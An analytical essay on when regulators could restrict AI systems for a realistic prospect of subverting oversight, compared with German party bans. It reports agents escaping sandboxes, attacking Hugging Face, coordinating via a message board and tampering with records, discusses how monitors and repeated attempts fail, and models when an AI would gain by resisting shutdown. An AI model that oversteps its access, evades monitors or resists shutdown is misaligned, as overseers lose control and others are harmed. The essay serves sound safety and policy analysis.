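Good evidence also supports the security reading. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not been running them on these tests. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, and the agents escaped by finding previously unknown flaws. Few companies would count protection against such flaws as a basic precaution.

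The word "rogue" has made the dispute harder to settle. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that calling agents "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. In late July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had stayed focused on their assigned tests and not pursued goals of their own. But METR later found that, to give the group information, some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. Even so, the group was still trying to pass the test, and neither report describes an attempt to harm people or take power, so the aims rule would probably not have restricted these agents.

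The same disagreement arises over Anthropic's own incidents. In one, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 real ones and broke into a company's application. It later recognised that it was in an account unrelated to the test, and stopped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists as causes both poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

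Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that control is not a solved problem and will need more investment as agents improve. They would put additional money into control before alignment, and make companies liable for what their agents do. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. A regulator applying the realistic-prospect condition could make the same mistake by assuming that a company's checks are in place.

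The readings have different consequences for the condition:

- If the main problem is alignment, the agents will bring the same tendency to every new set of checks, with more ability each time. A regulator should then set a wide safety margin and apply it to the model.
- If the main problem is security, OpenAI can remove the prospect of subversion by repairing its checks. The restriction belongs on the set-up, and the company should be able to get it lifted.
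- If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, the repairs work for now, but the company has to keep showing that they still work against each new model.

The third has the most support. OpenAI's results suggest that better checks would have helped a great deal, but the need for another pause in September suggests that one round of repairs was not enough. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, also reports researchers warning that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

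### From weak checks to strong ones

The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that the agents would cross a boundary to pass a test, and that they could get past the particular checks they faced. It is weaker evidence that they could get past the checks at a company that isolates its agents properly and reads their reasoning as they work.

In some incidents, agents exceeded their authority without having to escape any containment. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) discusses the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The agents already had internet access. Their actions are evidence of propensity, but they hardly show a realistic prospect of subverting oversight.

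OpenAI's evidence about stronger checks is encouraging but probably too favourable. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the monitor is likely to do better on this incident than on a new one. The recorded agents were also working without that monitor, and they might have reasoned or acted differently if they had known it was there.

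The hundredfold fall in the tendency to break into infrastructure also gives less protection when there are many agents. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents would attempt a break-in without the extra safeguards, and 0.05% with them. The expected number falls from 1,000 to 10, but if the agents act independently, the chance of at least one attempt is still 1 − 0.9995^20,000, or more than 99.99%. One agent may be enough, since a single request for help started the message board that 1,200 agents used. Separating agents from one another is therefore as important as making each of them better behaved.

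Repeated attempts can defeat even a strong check. Hugging Face found that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed (Fortune, 2026). If a check stopped 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 17,600 got through would be about 83%. The real attempts were not independent, because the agents told one another what had failed, which probably helped them. Such a check is reliable only if somebody notices the first few hundred failures and stops further attempts.

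What happened was still far from escape from human control. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into other systems and breaking out of a restricted environment, which have both happened, from full escape and infiltration by an AI insider, which remain hypothetical. In July, the agents defeated several checks for long enough to do real damage, but Hugging Face could still cut them off and OpenAI could still end their runs, which were the checks that mattered most for regaining control.

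The incident shows a realistic prospect of AI subverting checks like those OpenAI had in July. It does not show the same for the best checks available, but it makes it unreasonable to assume that those would hold. A developer that relies on stronger checks should have to show that outsiders have tried to defeat them using many agents and many attempts, with a model at least as capable as the one it wants to run.

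### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An incident can reveal that checks have failed, but a company also needs a way to judge a system that has caused no known trouble. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the company's models are safe enough. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing, and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also claims that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers, but only that they are "somewhat likely" to do so if hidden misalignment affects a model's behaviour everywhere.

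In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

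Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the argument much more easily than facts that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review is still useful because it separates the conclusion from the reasons for it. A reader who saw only that METR agreed the risk was low would not know how long it was likely to stay low.

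### Why the verdict expires

A verdict based on models' limited capabilities remains true of those models as long as nobody gives them much better tools or access, but it is weak evidence about the models that replace them.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's best models in mid-July had a quarter of the ability needed to cause a catastrophe unnoticed. If that ability doubles every four months, new models will reach that level in mid-March 2027. If it doubles every two months, they would have reached it in mid-November 2026, less than four weeks after METR published its review.

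Arguments based on alignment or safeguards can also fail, for example if retraining changes a model's behaviour or a company weakens its monitoring. But alignment and safeguards do not have to get worse as models improve, and a company can work to make both better. Capability normally increases, because increasing it is the purpose of the company's research. The company needs another argument ready by the time a limited-capability argument fails, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that Anthropic's evidence about alignment was not ready.

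In October 2025, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of their limited capabilities. In March 2026, METR judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low, relying partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. Both judgments may well have been right, but correct judgments about weaker models are poor evidence about a stronger one.

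The margin may already be small for automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

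A review of this kind should therefore expire. It could lapse after a fixed period or as soon as the company trains a model that scores above an agreed level, whichever comes first. Reviewers could also test the safeguards directly, so that the verdict does not depend on capability alone. METR has done this at OpenAI, and in October it reported gaps in the system the company used in July to monitor its internal agents.

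### Incidents that nobody has found

Evidence from incidents and reviews depends on somebody noticing what a system did. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system during a hacking test. Anthropic found out only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, so neither organisation knew about the break-in when METR gave its verdict on Opus 4.6 in March. METR was not strictly wrong to rely on public use, since the break-in happened during a test, but a clean record is less reassuring if a serious incident can go unnoticed for seven months.

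Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had selected and found all four known incidents again, but no others as serious. This is good evidence that such cases are rare, but finding four known incidents is only weak evidence of how many the search would miss. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find.

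Kapoor and Narayanan note that more OpenAI cases emerged in the weeks after the main reports, including agents that used an old wiki to communicate and others that attacked a software repository. They are encouraged that this behaviour became public while agents were still bad at hiding their traces. But any agents that hid their traces well would not have appeared among these cases.

METR offers some reason to doubt that agents tampered with records and erased all the evidence. The false records it found were obvious trials. If agents had managed to tamper without leaving evidence, METR would have expected to find some cases in between, and it found none. This argument is reasonable, but METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI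 Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more generally that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

### How often the checks held

A complete list of incidents would not give the rate at which checks fail, because that also requires the number of times they worked. The UK institute's test is a rare case in which the total number of runs is public. Bhushan reports unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models, or about 8%. Anthropic counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, or about 21%. If these are the same runs, the other models took unsanctioned actions in only one of their 79 runs. That would be a large difference between models, but these figures measure how often models misused access they already had, not how often a check stopped them.

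Even the number of agents in the Hugging Face incident is vague. METR describes it only as "tens of thousands", and OpenAI withheld some of the exact figures as commercially sensitive. The 1,200 agents that used the message board would be 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, but 1.3% if it launched 90,000.

Much less is known about everyday use, where agents work under the full set of safeguards. Two breaches would produce the same two incident reports whether there had been 100 attempts or a million. A regulator deciding whether a system has a realistic prospect of subverting its oversight would want to know roughly how often attempts succeed. Companies that monitor every run could help by publishing how many attempts their checks stopped and how many got through.

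## How human political actors and AI systems differ

The judges who refused to ban the NPD, a small far-right party in Germany, could count its members, votes and seats. Nobody has equally clear figures for an AI system. Parties and AI systems differ in other ways too, so a reason for requiring a realistic prospect of subversion that is decisive for parties may count for much less with AI. The main reasons were people's rights, distrust of weak forecasts, and the danger that governments will abuse a power to ban.

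Writers on AI have compared AI systems with quarantined patients, corporations and autocratic rulers, but seldom with banned political parties. The comparisons with parties below are therefore the author's own, except where they come from a source.

### Whose rights a restriction limits

Banning a political party, which has no feelings of its own, is objectionable because its members and voters lose some of their freedom of association and their equal say in how the country is run. Restricting an AI system also affects its developers and users, so their rights count against the restriction even if the system has no rights.

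The objection is usually weaker for AI. A firm that loses its coding agent for a month can still sue, lobby, and buy a different agent, whereas supporters of a banned party have lost one of their main ways of opposing the ban. The difference is smaller if millions of people rely on a model to read and write about politics, because withdrawing the model would then interfere with political life as well as business.

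The AI system might also have interests of its own. In 2025 the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims concluded that AI safety conflicts with AI welfare to a fair degree. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that the standard tools of oversight (confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown) would all seem to harm a being with interests. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) adds that many safety tests deceive the model about its situation. Adrià Moret argues in *AI Welfare Risks* that reinforcement learning could also harm near-future systems.

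All of this depends on whether AI systems can be harmed. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in a September essay that "AIs are not conscious. They do not feel, experience, or suffer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). He argues that when Claude talks about its inner life, it is repeating ideas that Anthropic trained into it. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, a critical essay, compares interviewing a model about its welfare to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky.

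This is a good reason to give a model's own testimony little weight. It doesn't show that the model feels nothing, because training could produce the same words whether or not the model feels anything. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, reports that experts put the probability of conscious AI at 4.5% or more in 2025 and at 50% by 2050. These estimates are only informed opinions, because there is no agreed test for consciousness, but they are too high to treat as zero.

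Even if AI systems have interests, looser oversight might not serve them. The online discussion *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* summarises an interview in which the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. An AI system that seized power could mistreat other AI systems at least as easily as people can.

### Suspension and deletion

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider the hardest case for oversight, in which future AI systems are legal persons with a right to continued existence. They don't think today's models qualify and don't recommend building any that would, but they argue that American law would allow a mandatory off-switch even for such systems.

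One argument for restricting AI systems starts from people's right to protection from catastrophic harm. When that right conflicts with another, courts look for the least restrictive measure that would protect people adequately. Turning a system off while saving its weights and current state takes away its liberty for a while, as quarantine and involuntary psychiatric commitment do to people, but doesn't end its existence. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify, especially if the danger was only predicted.

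Alexander and Simon point to *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) as a model for procedure. In that case, the US Supreme Court held that how much process a person is owed depends on the private interest at stake, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake, including how far extra safeguards would reduce it. Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted monitoring AI could suspend a dangerous system at once. A board of people and AI persons would then review the case, with an agent speaking for the suspended system.

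Quarantine is in some ways a better parallel for restricting AI than a party ban, because it ends when the danger does. A patient with a dangerous infection can be quarantined despite having no hostile aims and no prospect of subverting anything, so the realistic-prospect condition is not a general requirement for restricting people who have full rights.

The scheme has two weak points. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion, so much depends on whether the reviews are real. They pay less attention to theft. A thief can steal and run a saved copy of a dangerous system. Deleting every copy would remove that risk, so safety and AI welfare could conflict after all.

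### Who could abuse the power

A governing party that bans its rivals removes the people most likely to replace it. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and by mid-July his government had outlawed every party but his own.

Officials can use security powers to punish an AI company that defies them, even though restricting an AI model does not remove the opposition from parliament. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an article highly critical of the government, describes an example from February 2026. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain threat and barred it from government contracts after it refused to let the government use its product for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. This was a procurement dispute, not a safety restriction, but a government willing to do this might also use a power to halt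 dangerous models against a company whose limits it disliked.

The closest AI equivalent to banning the opposition would be a restriction that exempts the state. If a government kept the most capable models for itself and banned everyone else from running them, it could gain a lasting advantage over courts, journalists and rival parties. Fear of abuse is therefore a strong objection to such restrictions, but a weaker one to rules that also bind the government.

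Germany guards against the abuse of party bans partly by leaving them to its Constitutional Court. Legislators could design a similar safeguard for AI restrictions without also requiring a high probability of subversion. The risk of abuse is at least as strong a reason to use independent judges as it is to wait until subversion is likely.

### Votes, copies and access

The main differences in evidence and consequences are these:

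| | Political party | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of strength | Votes, members, money, allies | Ability, access, speed, number of copies |
| How strength grows | Usually over several elections | Sometimes in one new version |
| Evidence of aims | Programme, speeches, conduct | Tests, written reasoning, internal states, conduct |
| Undoing a mistaken restriction | Nobody can rerun the elections it missed | The operator can turn it back on |
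| Undoing a mistaken decision to wait | Voters can remove it, if elections survive | Its owners can shut it down, if no copy has escaped |

A political party has to persuade people to join if it wants ten times as many activists, whereas running ten times as many copies of an AI agent requires ten times as many chips. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members after half a century of recruiting, while OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Most of those agents did nothing outside their task, so these numbers don't measure power, but they show that a head count is a poor guide to an AI system's future strength.

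An AI system's access to the world is easier to control than a political party's. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes powerful AI as having every interface available to a remote worker, so it could use the internet, order materials and direct people. Somebody has to grant most of that access and can usually withdraw it in minutes, whereas a democratic government can't simply cut a legal party off from its voters. This advantage for AI oversight may not last. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, raised the possibility of "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. Such agents would depend much less on anyone's permission.

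Past performance is also a better guide to a political party's prospects than to the capabilities of the next AI model. The German court could look at fifty years of NPD results and reasonably expect the next few years to be similar. But Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the UK AI Security Institute's weakest sandbox undetected more than three times as often as earlier models.

### Aims that nobody publishes

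Parties have to advertise their aims to attract voters, and the German judges used the NPD's programme as evidence against it. Parties can also lie about their aims, as Hitler did in September 1930 when he testified before a court in Leipzig that the Nazis would seek power only by legal means.

An AI system has no political programme, so investigators must infer its aims from what it does. Good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims if the system has detected signs of a test. However, developers can study an AI system in ways that no court can study a party. They can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of its situation, read its written reasoning and examine its internal states.

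There is more evidence about an AI system's aims than about a political party's, but it is harder to interpret. This especially weakens the aims rule, under which a company restricts models only after confirming hostile aims, because that is the finding the company is least able to make.

### Whether threats and promises work

The threat of a ban can change a party, as it may have done with Turkey's Islamists and Batasuna's former supporters. Their leaders remembered the earlier bans and had reason to avoid another. With AI, the developer rather than the model remembers past restrictions, so fines and the threat of a halt probably work better on companies than on models.

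Alexander and Simon think that promises could influence sufficiently advanced systems directly. They draw on the "off-switch game", a mathematical model of when a machine would let a person turn it off. They argue that if the law guaranteed that any shutdown would be reversible and subject to review, the system would plausibly lose less by accepting a shutdown than by resisting it.

Suppose an AI system values staying active at 100, suspension with review at 80, and deletion at 0. If it resists, it stays active with probability s, and people delete it if it fails, so resisting has an expected value of 100 × s. If complying would lead to deletion, the system gains by resisting whenever s is above zero, but if complying would lead to suspension, it does better to comply as long as s is below 0.8.

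The promise must not protect systems that resist. If people merely suspended those too, resisting would be worth

100s + 80(1 − s) = 80 + 20s

which is more than 80 whenever s is above zero. The promise also fails once s rises above 0.8, so it would stop working just when the system had an excellent prospect of defeating its checks. It could supplement strong checks but not replace them. All of this assumes that the system cares about its own future and believes the promise, which nobody has shown for current models.

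Suleyman fears that teaching a system to care about its welfare will give it a motive to resist, and that an AI that thinks its rights are under attack could become impossible to control. He has continued to make this criticism, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* describes a related danger. Many control methods use one model to check another, and a monitor that regarded shutdown as harmful might shield the model it was supposed to watch. But the paper notes that nobody has established a link between welfare concern and such shielding in current models, and that concern for one another's welfare might also make agents cooperate more safely.

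Some experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought that AI safety and welfare tend to conflict. Others thought that giving AI systems contract, property and tort rights could serve both. Researchers could partly test these views by training otherwise identical models with and without material about their welfare, then comparing how often they resist shutdown. Until someone runs such a test, neither Suleyman's fear nor Alexander and Simon's hope is a strong reason to change the threshold for restrictions.

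### Winning power without subverting anything

A party can gain power lawfully, so a realistic prospect of winning an election is not a realistic prospect of subversion. In the Refah case, the European Court of Human Rights considered both the party's chance of governing alone and what it planned to do afterwards. If a court considered only the party's chance of governing, it could ban any popular opposition party.

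An actor that has gained power begins to subvert oversight when it stops others from being able to check or replace it. Hitler's appointment as chancellor in 1933 was lawful. That March, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament and so removed the means of controlling him.

AI systems do not stand for election, but people can choose to hand decisions over to them, which is the nearest parallel. A manager who lets a coding agent merge its own work has voluntarily given up a check on it. If the agent obtained that permission by falsifying its test results, it has subverted oversight. Even if the manager grants permission freely and the agent subverts nothing, the firm may find two years later that it can no longer take the decision back because nobody left there understands the code.

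### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how much control people should hand over to AI. Critics call one side's position "handoverism." Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI, which would then direct the future of the species.

In a lecture at Harvard in October, Ball had described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published a version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus*, in his own name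 rather than OpenAI's. A week earlier, Teslo had written in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had made similar remarks that month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes Altman saying that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up all control over the future to get it.

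Neither of them named Anthropic, but Mills (2026) did on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Her sources said that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

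Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing government to AI "a terrible idea" but has mixed views about letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans, and Axios stood by its story.

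The public positions are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. As Castro points out, Altman's statements resemble Amodei's, and none of the executives involved defended letting AI govern. The evidence about private opinion is weaker. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but that estimate is one writer's impression, not a survey result.

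It is unresolved whether handing over enough tasks to AI amounts to handing over government. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that people already give AI some decisions when they let it write code. In September, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase. Amodei says he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he has not said where the limit should be. A company could approach that limit by handing over one sensible task at a time. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) describes researchers' warnings about "gradual disempowerment", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics any more.

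Amodei's distinction works best if it depends on whether people can take a decision back from AI. A city that lets AI drive its buses can rehire drivers, at least for the first few years. A country that let AI allocate its whole budget might have no officials left who could write one. Apollo Research's proposal, which Mowshowitz describes, would help people notice the change early by having AI companies report to governments on how much of the relevant work they have automated.

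The realistic-prospect condition can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't apply to decisions that people hand over freely. But how they came to agree matters. If a system gave its overseers misleading advice about whether to trust it with more decisions, their consent would be a result of subversion.

### A faction that gets its prospects from AI

Some threats combine a human group's aims with an AI system's abilities. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes one such threat. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, but AI could do much of the work those others do. The paper warns of AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

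Large conspiracies are fragile because somebody usually talks. Suppose that each member of a plot independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. With 500 members, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If AI agents that never exposed the plot replaced 450 of the members, the chance would be 0.99^50, or about 60%. The plot would be about ninety times more likely to stay hidden, even though its aims and popularity were the same.

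A court that looked only at a party's votes and members would miss this. The German test can account for it because judges also consider a party's resources and methods, but they would need to know which AI systems the party controlled. Tests of the AI system alone could also miss the danger. A system that does exactly what its operators ask has not subverted its own oversight, even if it helps them escape the courts, elections and chains of command that constrain them.

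If a weak group could realistically subvert oversight only by using AI, restricting its access to AI seems better than banning the group, because this removes what makes the group dangerous while its members keep their political rights. This won't work if the group already runs the AI company or the government, because it would then control the access limits. In that case, someone outside its control would need to see how it uses the system.

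Refusal is another check. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. Anthropic wants Claude to feel free to act as a "conscientious objector", according to the constitution it uses to shape the model's behaviour. Suleyman objects that the term is loaded. He is right that a model that thinks it knows better than its overseers is a risk, but a model that obeys every order would be ideal for anyone planning a coup. Refusing to help is also very different from subverting oversight, because a model that openly declines a task leaves people free to retrain it, replace it or do the work themselves.

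### Whether weaker rights mean a lower bar

AI systems have weaker rights than citizens, or none, which seems to justify restricting them on a smaller chance of subversion. Rights were the strongest reason for making governments wait before banning a party, even when the expected-loss rule favoured a ban. Without rights, much of the case for waiting disappears.

One reply is that the people affected by a restriction still have rights. Those rights matter much less for a temporary pause, when these people can receive compensation, than for a permanent ban on a field of research, which would limit what scientists may investigate and publish. Another reply is that officials can abuse restrictions regardless of who has rights. Independent review addresses much of that worry, so a restriction without it should face a higher bar.

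The hardest reply to assess concerns moral uncertainty. Suppose there is a 5% chance that each running copy of a model matters as much as a person. With a million copies, the interests at stake equal, on average, those of 50,000 people. If copies count separately, which philosophers dispute, that would be a powerful objection to deleting them all. It is a much weaker objection to suspending them, because a suspended system experiences nothing and can resume later. It is no objection to a rule against building the system, because an unbuilt model has no interests to harm.

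The inference is therefore right about most temporary restrictions, mainly because a pause does little harm and people can reverse it. That would justify a lower bar even if AI systems had full rights, as it does for patients in quarantine. Weak rights are a worse reason because moral status is uncertain, and a rule that depends on AI systems having none would lose its justification if somebody showed otherwise.

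Restricting AI at a lower probability of harm need not mean accepting a lower standard of proof. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), which Alexander and Simon cite, the US Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence before a state could commit somebody to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. A regulator could likewise pause a model over a one-in-a-hundred chance that it will defeat its checks, but require good evidence that the chance is that high before extending the pause.
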